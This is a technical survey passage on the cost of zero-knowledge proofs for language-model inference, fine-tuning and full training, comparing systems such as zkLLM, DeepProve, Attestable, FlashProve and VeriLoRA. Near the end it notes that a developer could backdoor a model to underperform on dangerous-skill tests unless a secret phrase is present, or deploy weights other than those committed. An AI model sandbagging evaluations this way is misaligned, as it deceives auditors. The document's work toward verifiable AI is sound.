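Solberg lists how much work each operation takes in Sable, so it is possible to count the work for one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 64 layers, when it processes 4,096 tokens. Each layer has about 488 million weights and takes about 4.2 trillion ordinary operations.

The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, is 27,648 numbers wide. For each of those positions and each token, the prover commits to four numbers and makes six lookups, for a total of 453 million commitments and 679 million lookups. For softmax, each of the 40 attention heads has about 8.65 million scores, including padding, and each score needs one commitment and one lookup.

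| Part of the layer | Numbers committed | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs | 84 million | 168 million |
| Preparing queries, keys and values for attention | 113 million | 109 million |
| Softmax | 346 million | 346 million |
| Combining values using the attention weights | 105 million | 168 million |
| Feed-forward block | 453 million | 679 million |
| Rounding the outputs and adding them to the running state | 147 million | 210 million |
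| Total | 1.25 billion | 1.68 billion |

Multiplying the lookups by 64 gives a figure within 0.2% of the total Solberg reports for the whole model. Padding raises the number of committed values to about 1.3 billion per layer.

The computation has about 3,300 ordinary operations for every committed number. In Solberg's cost model, committing to one number takes about 0.23 billionths of a second on an H100, and a lookup takes up to 0.15 billionths. At the reference run's speed, the same chip could do about 94,000 ordinary operations in the time it takes to commit to one number.

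For the whole layer, the commitments take about 0.29 seconds and the lookups up to 0.25 seconds. Together they take around 50 times as long as the plain computation, which takes about 0.01 seconds. The finished prover took about 2.5 times as long as the cost model predicted for this input, partly because many steps were too short to keep the GPU busy. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so these figures exclude the time needed to hide the weights.

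Attention accounts for more of the work when texts are longer. At 16,384 tokens, there are 16 times as many softmax lookups but only about four times as many of the others, so softmax's share of the lookups rises from 21% to 48%.

### Where provers spend their time

Xia and colleagues measured six provers, along with seven kernels that account for most proving time. On an A100, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with zkLLM took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048. They report that the proofs took 341 and 249 times as long as the plain computation.

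Those multiples may be too low. They imply that the plain computation took 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, about what an A100 needs for all 32 layers. If Xia and colleagues compared the proof of one layer with a run of the whole model, the multiple for a single layer would be 32 times higher, or roughly 8,000 to 11,000.

The largest cost varies with the prover and the length of the input:

| Prover and task | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
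|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer, 1,024 tokens | Openings | 36% |
| zkLLM, one layer, 2,048 tokens | Witness generation | 44% |
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, 64 tokens | Openings | 47% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumcheck | 80% to 85% |
| ZKTorch, feed-forward blocks only | Commitments | 56% |

In VeriLoRA, opening the fixed weights of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, so the time spent on weights fell from about 0.18 seconds per token to less than 0.006. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shorter input and 54.6 seconds for the longer one.

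Proving several texts together has the same effect. Sable proved four 4,096-token texts in 2.74 times the time it needed for one. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, four texts took only 2.15 times as long as one. Each token in that model uses about a tenth of the weights, but every proof has to open all of them.

Moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues could measure it. Memory was a problem mainly when it ran out. VeriLoRA's proof for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB card. For 2,048 tokens, it needed at least 45 GB and took 327 seconds on a larger card. Ordinary server memory can run out too. For a model with only 270 million parameters, DeepProve needed 60 GB for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. Sable ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU when given eight 4,096-token texts at once.

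Xia and colleagues also made four software changes to zkLLM, which together cut the time to prove one layer only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3. But a different algorithm for multi-scalar multiplication added 1.3 seconds because it slowed small openings. Generating the witness with integers added 2.2 seconds, although the same change saved 4.8 on another server.

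Software can still make a large difference in another prover, Sable. Solberg recorded the GPU commands for one layer and replayed them for most of the others, which cut the time for a complete proof from 133 to 106 seconds. Later changes brought it down to 92 seconds.

### Faster hardware

Many accelerators show large gains over ordinary processors but much smaller gains over GPUs or earlier accelerators. Xia and colleagues collect the designers' reported figures. The baselines differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

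| Design | Hardware | Compared with a CPU | Compared with a GPU or earlier accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | GPU tensor cores | 955 times as fast | 36 times (ordinary GPU units) |
| PipeSC, sumcheck only | Custom chip | up to 2,756 times | 5 times (GPU) |
| zkPHIRE | Custom chip | 1,486 times | 12 times (earlier design of equal area) |
| SZKP | Custom chip | over 400 times | 12 times (GPU) |
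| UniZK | Custom chip | 97 times | 46 times (GPU) |

TensorZKP builds field arithmetic out of the low-precision matrix products that tensor cores do well. MORPH, the system in *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (2026), does something similar on Google's TPUs. Existing algorithms for GPUs and other hardware ran about 30 times slower when moved directly to TPUs. MORPH therefore rewrites the arithmetic and divides the work so that the chips don't have to exchange data. According to Xia and colleagues, it reached up to ten times a GPU's throughput on the number-theoretic transform, a finite-field version of the Fourier transform that many provers use to encode data. It only matched the GPU on multi-scalar multiplication.

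Speeding up one kernel leaves the rest of the proof as slow as before. If a kernel takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole proof becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Openings take 36% of zkLLM's time at 1,024 tokens, so even making them instantaneous would speed up the proof by only 1.56 times. In practice, a GPU system called Chimera made sumcheck about 8 times as fast but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because commitments became the next bottleneck.

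Different kernels also need different improvements. On the A100, encoding used about 75% of the available memory bandwidth, so faster memory would help. Lookups used at most 5% of it, because threads spent much of their time waiting for one another. Sumcheck was limited by how many integer instructions the chip can issue.

Only three of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested on a neural network, and all three tests used image-style convolutional networks rather than language models. Nine focused mainly on multi-scalar multiplication or the number-theoretic transform, which older proof systems rely on. None was designed around lookups for non-linear layers, and only one accelerated witness generation. The standard benchmarks are also much smaller than a language model, so the results are little guide to how these chips would perform on a witness of several terabytes.

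A custom chip could also become outdated before it is ready. Proof systems have moved within a few years from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones, and from elliptic curves towards hashes. Reusing programmable AI chips carries less of this risk, and AI developers already own them.

### Numbers that suit both models and proofs

If a model ran entirely on suitable integers, the chip could produce much of the witness while running the model, so the prover would not have to translate a floating-point calculation and then repeat it in slow field arithmetic. In zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, witness generation takes 44% of the proving time, so removing it completely would make proving about 1.8 times as fast.

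Sable already uses 8-bit integers for its matrix products, with exact sums. Generating the witness three times takes about 0.13 seconds per layer at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 9% of the proving time. Most of the remaining time goes to lookups, commitments and openings, which are still needed with integer arithmetic.

The integer model is also less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit floating-point format. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Using 12 bits for queries and keys removed 37% of the gap in perplexity, but Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

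*FlashProve-Next* raises the more basic objection that an integer copy is not the model the customer used. Small differences between the two can change a token, and then an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. The paper's own sampled proofs instead cover the original floating-point calculation and allow limited rounding errors. This leaves normal serving unchanged, but the guarantee covers only cheating that affects more than a chosen share of the work.

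A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. When handling 32 requests at once, Solberg's integer engine generated 429 tokens a second, about a fifth fewer than an 8-bit floating-point version on the same GPU. It also took more than twice as long to produce the first token.

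## What does it cost to prove a language model's output, and how fast is that falling?

The fastest systems of 2026 can prove 50 to 110 tokens a second on one H100, for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. That takes roughly 100 times as much chip time as running the same tokens through the model in parallel. In 2024, proving one run of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, took more than an hour.

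The cost of proving a language model's output has clearly fallen substantially. The rate of decline is harder to determine because the published figures come from different models, chips and input lengths, and newer proofs cover more of the model's computation.

### The main systems

ZKML, the 2024 system behind the hour-long proof, translates a model into equations for a general-purpose prover, while zkLLM and zkGPT are built around the sumcheck protocol. DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated text at once, and zkAgent does this for the transcripts of AI agents. Three mathematicians founded the Israeli startup Attestable in 2025. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company hopes that AI labs and governments will use its proofs to show one another how they run their systems.

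*NanoZK* and Xia et al. collect the developers' own figures for most of these systems. The table's proof size for DeepProve comes from tests by Xia et al. on a different small model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2 | Server processor | 67 minutes | 7.8 KB |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 seconds | under 200 KB |
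| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, about 32 tokens | Server processor | 21.8 seconds | 101 KB |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2, whole text | Server processor | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token | 13 to 18 MB |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2, 512 tokens | Server processor | 0.30 seconds per token | – |
| NanoZK, 2026 | One block, 128 numbers wide | Server processor | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, 16,000 tokens | H100 | 0.019 seconds per token | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |

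Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. DeepProve's verifier takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and Attestable's takes 0.16 to 0.65 seconds on an ordinary processor. NanoZK produces a separate proof for each layer, which makes checking slower. In a test with layers up to 256 numbers wide, checking twelve layers one after another took 41 seconds.

Memory limits which models a system can handle. zkLLM processes a model one layer at a time, and Xia and colleagues measured its peak GPU memory at 29 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. DeepProve failed on a model of that size in every configuration they tried, sometimes because it ran out of memory.

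NanoZK's headline figure for GPT-2 is a projection. GPT-2's layers are 768 numbers wide, but the largest complete block that NanoZK proved was 128 wide, and at 256 the proof no longer fit in 64 GB of memory. For the full width, the paper projects 68 seconds per block on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve blocks. Attention accounts for 25 of those 68 seconds. On a CPU, attention took 184 seconds at a width of 256. The full width needs four times as many rows of equations, so it would take about 737 seconds. To reduce that to 25 seconds, the GPU would have to be about 30 times as fast as the CPU, which is the top of the paper's assumed range of 15 to 30.

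Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed *OpenLLM* for flexibility more than speed. It has a separate proof method for each common operation, and developers can combine these methods to cover models with different designs. The researchers report smaller proofs, less work for the verifier and better numerical accuracy. They also say OpenLLM outperforms earlier complete systems, but describe its efficiency as only competitive with the best interactive provers.

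### GPT-2 as a yardstick

GPT-2 gives the cleanest trend because most of these systems have a result for it. Xia and colleagues convert the results to seconds per token. For zkGPT, they use a length of 32 tokens, inferred from the size of its matrices. The first row below assumes ZKML's run was the same length.

| System | Seconds per token | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | about 126 | |
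| zkGPT, 2025 | 0.68 | 185 times |
| DeepProve, 2026 | 0.34 to 0.47 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| zkAgent, 2026 | 0.30 | 1.1 to 1.6 times |

Almost all of the fall in proving time came in one step, the 185-fold gain that Qu and colleagues report for zkGPT over ZKML. Both systems ran on processors with 32 threads, so the gain must come mostly from a better protocol and better software. zkLLM had already proved GPT-2's output in 15.8 seconds in 2024, but it used an A100 GPU, while zkGPT came close to that time without a GPU.

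The cost per token fell by slightly over half in about a year, from zkGPT to zkAgent. Better proofs may not explain all of that drop. zkGPT ran on an Intel processor from 2017, while zkAgent ran on one from a generation that Intel launched in 2024. zkAgent's text was also 16 times as long, which spread the fixed work of opening the weights over more tokens.

Input length also makes it hard to place zkLLM on this trend. Xia and colleagues found that its public code can't handle prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens. If the GPT-2 run used 1,024 tokens, 15.8 seconds works out to 0.015 seconds per token, a twentieth of zkAgent's per-token time two years later. The A100 would explain part of that gap, but we can't tell how much from the table.

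The developers' rates can also leave out part of the prover's work. DeepProve first runs the converted model to produce the witness, and starts its proving timer only afterwards. Xia and colleagues repeated one of its published tests, with the 270-million-parameter model and 512 tokens, and measured 57 tokens a minute, close to the published 64. But the whole job took 1,615 seconds, two-thirds of it before the timer started, so the overall rate was 19 tokens a minute.

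### Proving a whole answer at once

zkLLM and zkGPT prove one forward pass, so the simplest way to prove an answer is to make a separate proof for every new token, covering the prompt and the answer up to that point. With a prompt of 64 tokens and an answer of 512, the 512 proofs would process 163,584 tokens in total.

A single proof can replace all of them because a token's internal values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prover runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model once, then proves that this pass was correct and that each token of the answer follows from the scores before it. In the example, the proof covers 575 tokens, about 285 times fewer.

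Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as the previous state of the art. The GPT-2 table shows a gain of at most two times, and proving the whole text at once probably explains most of the difference. zkGPT needs 21.8 seconds to prove one new token, while DeepProve averages 0.34 to 0.94 seconds per token across the two models its developers tested, which makes it 23 to 64 times as fast.

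Longer answers also take less time per token to prove, because the fixed work is spread over more tokens. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a GPU with a 64-token prompt, proving 32 new tokens took 352 seconds, or 11 seconds each. Proving 512 took 1,319 seconds, or 2.6 seconds each.

This improvement can happen only once, because a system that processes each token a single time has no repetition of this kind left to remove. Further gains have to come from proofs that need less computation per token or from faster hardware.

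Adding machines makes a proof finish sooner but doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens of GPT-2 a minute on one server, and its developers report up to 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work. If the higher figure is also for GPT-2, proving is 10.7 times faster, but the cost per token falls only if it takes fewer than 10.7 times as many machines. Splitting the work also reduces the memory each machine needs, which could matter more for large models.

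### Why a line through different models misleads

Published proving times, plotted by date, would jump sharply in both directions, partly because they were measured on different hardware. In 2024, zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. A 2025 paper on another system, zkPyTorch, gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, as the IT company noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. The zkPyTorch figure is nearly 400 times higher, but it is for one processor core, while zkLLM used a whole A100.

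Proving time per token falls from 0.39 seconds in zkLLM to 0.019 seconds in Attestable, a factor of 21. Attestable's model is also 2.4 times as large, so the speedup adjusted for size is about 50-fold if proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Some of this speedup comes from the newer chip. An H100 has about three times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of an A100 and about twice the memory bandwidth. If the H100 made proving two to three times as fast, then better protocols, better software and longer inputs account for the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 25.

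But the baseline is uncertain. Xia and colleagues used zkLLM's public code to time the proof of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and their result implies that all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes. That is 1.9 times what zkLLM's developers reported for a model nearly twice as large. With this measurement as the baseline, the size-adjusted gain is about 175-fold instead of 50-fold. The public code also omits an essential check that ties the values of the weights to the claim being proved, so a proof still passes if someone changes only the weights. A proof that includes this check might take longer.

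### Attestable's 53 tokens a second

Attestable published its results in August 2026 in the post *Proving LLMs at scale*. On one H100, it proved a single 16,000-token sequence at 53 tokens a second, a rate at which the full proof takes about five minutes. It proved four 4,000-token sequences together on the same hardware at 77 tokens a second.

The company's launch announcement said that experts had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible, and that it had solved the problem. noze compares this with the technical post, which describes the results as alpha and lists several limits:

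- The prover handles at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can accept.
- It converts the inputs of every matrix product to 8-bit integers, though it proves the non-linear operations in floating point. The proof therefore doesn't cover the ordinary 16-bit model.
- The post doesn't name the proof system or give its main settings, so outsiders can't check the claimed security level of 100 bits.
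- It doesn't state how much memory the prover needs.

Attestable's speed of 77 tokens a second is plausible, because Sable, the prover with a published design discussed in the previous section, comes close to it. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92 seconds, or about 45 tokens a second, and reached about 65 a second when proving four such texts at once. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, so Attestable appears to do more work in less time.

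The overhead of proving 53 tokens a second depends on how fast the model would run without a proof. An H100 generating a single answer has to read all 62 GB of the model's 16-bit weights for every token. It reads about 3.35 TB a second, so it can generate at most about 54 tokens a second. By that comparison, proving the answer takes about as long as generating it.

That comparison is misleading because providers generate many answers at once, and a prover works on finished text, which a chip can process in parallel. The multiples in the table are estimates based on the reference run's speed of 400 trillion operations per second, counting two operations per parameter per token.

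| Plain work on one H100 | Tokens a second | Attestable's proof takes |
|---|---|---|
| Write one answer, 16-bit weights | 54 | the same time |
| Write one answer, 8-bit weights | 108 | 2 times as long |
| Write many answers together | 1,300 to 2,200 | 24 to 41 times as long |
| Process existing text in parallel, 16-bit | 6,500 | 120 times as long |
| Process existing text in parallel, 8-bit | 12,900 | 240 times as long |

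The third row divides parallel throughput by three to five, the range Karvonen and colleagues give for the throughput advantage of checking text over generating it. The last row assumes that 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast. All the rows leave out the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. Including it would lower the multiples for parallel processing somewhat.

For a verifier choosing between a proof and a rerun, the right comparison is with parallel processing, where the proof costs about 120 times as much as the rerun, or 84 times with the four shorter texts. The third row shows how much proofs would add to a provider's computing bill, at least for the tokens its model writes.

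### FlashProve and a second estimate

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which is separate from the sampled proofs of FlashProve-Next. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Such proofs would also expose a reseller that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model.

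Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only about 17 billion for each token. By the same yardstick as before, an H100 could process about 11,800 tokens a second in parallel without proving them, so the proof takes 107 times as long. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. This figure is probably lower because mixtures of experts usually run less efficiently than dense models, which makes the computation without a proof slower than the yardstick assumes.

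So FlashProve and Attestable have almost the same overhead, although one model has 13 times as many parameters as the other. A reasonable estimate for the best provers of late 2026 is therefore about 100 times the plain parallel computation. FlashProve's result is easier to build on because its code is open for outsiders to inspect.

Xia and colleagues, citing the Hollow-LLM attack (2026), note that a valid proof from either system does not necessarily show that a large model did useful work.

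### A frontier model's daily traffic

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Suppose one frontier model had that much traffic and used 100 billion parameters for each token. If proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used, FlashProve's proving speed would fall from 110 tokens a second to about 19.

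| Share of traffic proved | Tokens a day | H100s needed | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 25 trillion | 15.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| 0.01% | 2.5 billion | 1,550 | $140,000 |

Proving everything would take more than 900 times as many chips as the reference run used. It would also add about $56 per million tokens, compared with typical prices of a few dollars. The added cost is calculated at $3.80 per chip-hour, which is the reference run's rate if the run cost $100 million.

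The percentage overhead doesn't depend on the volume of traffic. If a proof takes 107 times as long as parallel processing, proving 0.01% of the tokens adds about 1.1% to the chip time for reading prompts. Writing answers takes three to five times as much chip time per token, so proving the same share of tokens adds only 0.2% to 0.4% to the chip time for writing.

Most verifiers wouldn't need to have even 0.01% of a model's output proved, since a random sample of 3,200 conversations is usually enough to catch a provider who misreports 0.1% of all its conversations. At 6,000 tokens per conversation, the sample contains 19 million tokens, which 12 H100s could prove in a day for about $1,100. Cankaya's emulator could check the same sample with about 30 server processors, but someone would have to load the secret weights onto them, while a zero-knowledge proof lets the provider keep the weights.

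A sample this small would almost always miss a single altered answer, but the provider could offer to prove any answer that a user disputes. By the estimate above, proving a 6,000-token conversation would take one H100 a little over five minutes and cost about 34 cents.

These estimates extend FlashProve's result to a model that uses about six times as many parameters per token. They could be too low for long conversations, where attention accounts for more of the computation. They could also be too low for short conversations, unless the provider proves many of them together.

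## How much more does it cost to prove training?

Proving a training step requires everything that proving an answer does, plus proofs of the backward pass and the optimiser update, and a new commitment to the weights. Researchers have proved complete steps only for networks with around ten million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, they have proved fine-tuning steps that change only a small add-on.

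### What a training step adds

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = XW. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient for Y, and needs two more products of the same size: XᵀG, which is used to update the weights, and GWᵀ, which is the gradient for the layer below (ᵀ swaps rows and columns). Sumcheck handles all three products in the same way, so this part of the proof takes about three times as much work as for the forward pass alone, and the plain computation also triples.

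Non-linear functions need separate treatment, because the backward pass uses their slopes instead of their values. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found a way for both passes to share one record. Their networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the backward pass, the gradient stays the same wherever the number was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. For each number z, the prover commits to its size |z| and to a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. It then proves that

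z = |z| × (2s − 1), output = |z| × s, new gradient = old gradient × s.

For example, if z is −3, its size is 3 and s is 0, so the output and the new gradient must both be 0. A random number from the verifier combines the three equations into one.

Language models use smoother activation functions, for which one bit isn't enough. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the VeriLoRA paper, uses one lookup table for the activation function and another for its slope. Each also needs the usual lookups to check rounding.

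The optimiser adds square roots and divisions. AdamW, a common choice, divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. The prover can supply the root and prove that it is correct. For example, to prove that the square root of 50 rounds down to 7, it shows that 50 is at least 7² and less than 8².

A full-size step of the reference run processes 16 million tokens but updates each of the 405 billion weights only once, so proving the update should take little compute compared with the training step itself. If the update needs ten committed numbers and ten lookups per weight, including the new weights and averages, proving it would take about 26 minutes on one H100 at the rates Solberg gives for Sable. The training step takes about 27 H100-hours.

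A slower commitment scheme adds more work to training than to inference, because a trainer has to commit to new weights after every step, while an inference provider can commit once. The prover in *zkLLMPoT*, which uses elliptic curves, takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an A100. At that rate, committing to the reference model's weights and both running averages would take 42 to 48 A100-hours per step. Hash-based commitments like Sable's therefore suit pre-training much better.

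### Linking a million steps

The verifier also has to know that step 500,000 started from the weights that step 499,999 produced. Each proof therefore refers to two commitments, one to the training state before the step and one to the state after it. The state after one step must match the state before the next.

If every training step has its own proof, the verifier's work grows with the number of steps. For one fine-tuning step of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, Liao and colleagues' proof takes 3.7 seconds to check and comes with 233 MB of commitments. If each of the reference run's 1.155 million steps required the same checking time and commitment size, checking the proofs one after another would take about 50 days, and the commitments would fill 269 TB.

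Recursive proofs avoid this by treating the verifier's check as one more computation to prove. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that the proof for step 1 passes the check. The proof for step 3 does the same with the proof for step 2, and so on. The verifier therefore needs to check only the last proof. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, works this way. Its proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

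The prover saves nothing. It still has to prove every step, and now it has to prove all the checks as well.

zkDL shortens the proof differently, by stacking the matrices from many layers and steps and proving them together. If the prover stacks N matrix products, the sumcheck part of the proof is only slightly longer than for one, and the commitments grow with the square root of N. But the prover still has to commit to every number in every step. One real advantage is that the prover doesn't have to follow the order of training, so different machines could work on different parts of a finished run at the same time.

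### What researchers have proved so far

The table lists the main results in order of model size. It shows commitment time separately where the developers report it, except for zkDL, whose figure is a single total. The figures for Kaizen and for ZKAudit, a 2024 system for auditing training, come from *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving one step | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
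| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s | included |
| zkDL | 8-layer network | 10 million | under 1 s | – |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s | 218 s |
| VeriLoRA | Six language models, small add-on only | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s | 156 to 554 s |

zkDL and Kaizen handle networks of about the same size, yet their times differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Parameter counts are a poor guide here. VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it can do far more arithmetic per parameter than a plain layered network. Kaizen also makes its proofs recursive, while zkDL's prover was written for GPUs and processes a batch of 64 images in parallel.

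Even for small networks, rerunning a training step takes much less compute than proving it. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited one step by re-execution in about 6 seconds, which they calculate is 220 times more efficient than Kaizen.

The overhead is harder to estimate for language models. VeriLoRA's published overhead is about 1,000 times the plain training step, but Xia and colleagues measured an overhead five to eleven times as large on a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column divides each proving time by the multiple they report.

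| Length of text | Proving time | Multiple of the plain step | Implied plain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 s | 5,000 | 7.6 ms |
| 512 tokens | 76 s | 9,000 | 8.5 ms |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100 | 23 ms |

Neither paper explains the gap. Different hardware can't be the reason, since both teams used an A100 with 80 GB of memory. Longer texts raise the multiple, but it is already 5,000 at 64 tokens.

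The two multiples probably differ because they use different baselines. A fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens takes about 57 trillion operations for the whole model. An A100 would have to run at eight times its peak speed to finish that in 23 milliseconds, so Xia and colleagues probably timed one of the model's 32 layers. The published multiple implies that a plain step takes 0.12 to 0.25 seconds, which is realistic for a whole model.

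It is still unclear how much of the model the proof covers. If it covers all 32 layers, the measured multiples are 32 times too high, and the true overhead is about 160 to 350 times. If it covers one layer, the multiples are right, but proving a whole step on 2,048 tokens would take more than two hours.

The timings are more consistent with a proof of one layer than of the whole model. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters increased the proving time by only 18% to 29%, although the larger model has 40 layers instead of 32 and each layer is a quarter wider. Until someone confirms what the timings cover, 5,000 to 11,000 is the more cautious estimate for this prover.

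### Why a small adapter is easier

VeriLoRA proves training done with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the short side of B and A is 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The prover doesn't have to commit to the frozen weights again after each step, and it can skip computing XᵀG for most of them, which removes nearly a third of the matrix arithmetic. VeriLoRA also adapts only one matrix in each layer's attention block and uses plain gradient steps, which involve no running averages, square roots or divisions.

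But most of the saving comes from processing less data. Each step in VeriLoRA's tests used a single text, while a full-size step of the reference run used about 2,000 texts of 8,192 tokens. A fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps with 2,048 tokens each processes about 20 million tokens, and the reference run processed about 760,000 times as many.

Proving a whole fine-tuning job may therefore be practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers the AdamW optimiser in its proofs and combines the proofs for all steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The certificate also shows that the job used data from a committed list and kept to a quota for each source.

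Each 2,048-token step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove on two to four GPUs, so 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours. The system's simplified arithmetic also lowers the model's quality, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear how these times compare with VeriLoRA's.

### Proving the result instead of the process

A verifier who cares only about what the finished model can do doesn't need a proof of training at all. *zkLLMPoT* describes a proof of a model's score on a test, which works as follows:

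1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

The order matters because a developer who saw the test first could train the model to pass it. The score can be the average loss on ordinary text, the difference in loss between two groups of texts, or how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

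For a 13-billion-parameter model and a test of 512 tokens, proving takes about 131 seconds on an A100, however many steps the training took. That figure adds up separate measurements and estimates for each type of operation, because no complete proof was timed. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the time in the smaller models tested. Committing to the 13 billion weights takes another 27 to 31 minutes but is done only once per model. Committing to the reference model's weights would take 14 to 16 hours on one A100.

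A test of 512 tokens is tiny, though. A thorough evaluation with 10 million tokens would need about 19,500 such proofs and take the A100 a month, which is still very little compared with proving a training run.

The method also lets the developer keep more information secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training reveals the training procedure because the procedure is part of the claim being proved, and that procedure is often a trade secret. With zkLLMPoT, the developer only has to reveal the model's architecture and the test.

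The verifier gives up any knowledge of how the weights were produced. A developer could use ten times the permitted compute, or copy a rival's weights, and the proof would still pass. The proof also can't establish which data the model was trained on. An unusually low loss on a banned document suggests that the model memorised it, but an ordinary loss doesn't show that the document was absent from training.

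Even a rule about capabilities would need more than this proof. A developer could train a model to score badly on a test of dangerous skills unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer could also commit to a harmless model and deploy another, so the verifier would have to check that users' answers come from the committed weights.

### The bill for a full run

The reference run took about 3,000 H100-years of computing. Based on published overheads, proving every step would take hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much.

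The highest overhead estimate is 500,000 times, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues. It is within the usual range for general-purpose proof systems. zkDL's result implies a similar order of magnitude. One step of its network takes about 6 × 10 million × 64, or 3.8 billion, operations. An H100 running at the reference run's speed would do that in about 10 millionths of a second, so a one-second proof has an overhead of 100,000 times. A prover five times slower would reach 500,000.

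This calculation overstates zkDL's overhead, because training such a small network would never use an H100 that efficiently. Small proofs also leave much of a chip's capacity unused, so they are a poor basis for predicting the cost of large ones.

The most optimistic figure comes from inference, where the best provers of late 2026 take about 100 times as long as the plain computation. The multiple for training could be similar. If the backward pass needs about as many commitments and lookups as the forward pass, adding it doubles that part of the prover's work and triples the plain computation.

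But Sable and Attestable's prover rely on 8-bit integers, and gradients vary so much in size that they may need more digits and therefore more lookups. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues list proves full training of a model with billions of parameters, so the figure of 100 is a target rather than a measured result.

| Multiple | Basis | H100-years | Time on the run's 16,384 chips | Cost |
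|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Best inference provers | 300,000 | 18 years | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA, published | 3 million | 180 years | $100 billion |
| 11,000 | VeriLoRA, highest measured | 33 million | 2,000 years | $1.1 trillion |
| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' estimate | 1.5 billion | 92,000 years | $50 trillion |

The two VeriLoRA rows assume that proving increases compute by the same factor for full training as for fine-tuning, and that this factor would be the same on H100s as on A100s. Even by the lowest estimate in the table, the proof would occupy ten million H100s for 11 days, and proving a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 26 times as much compute.

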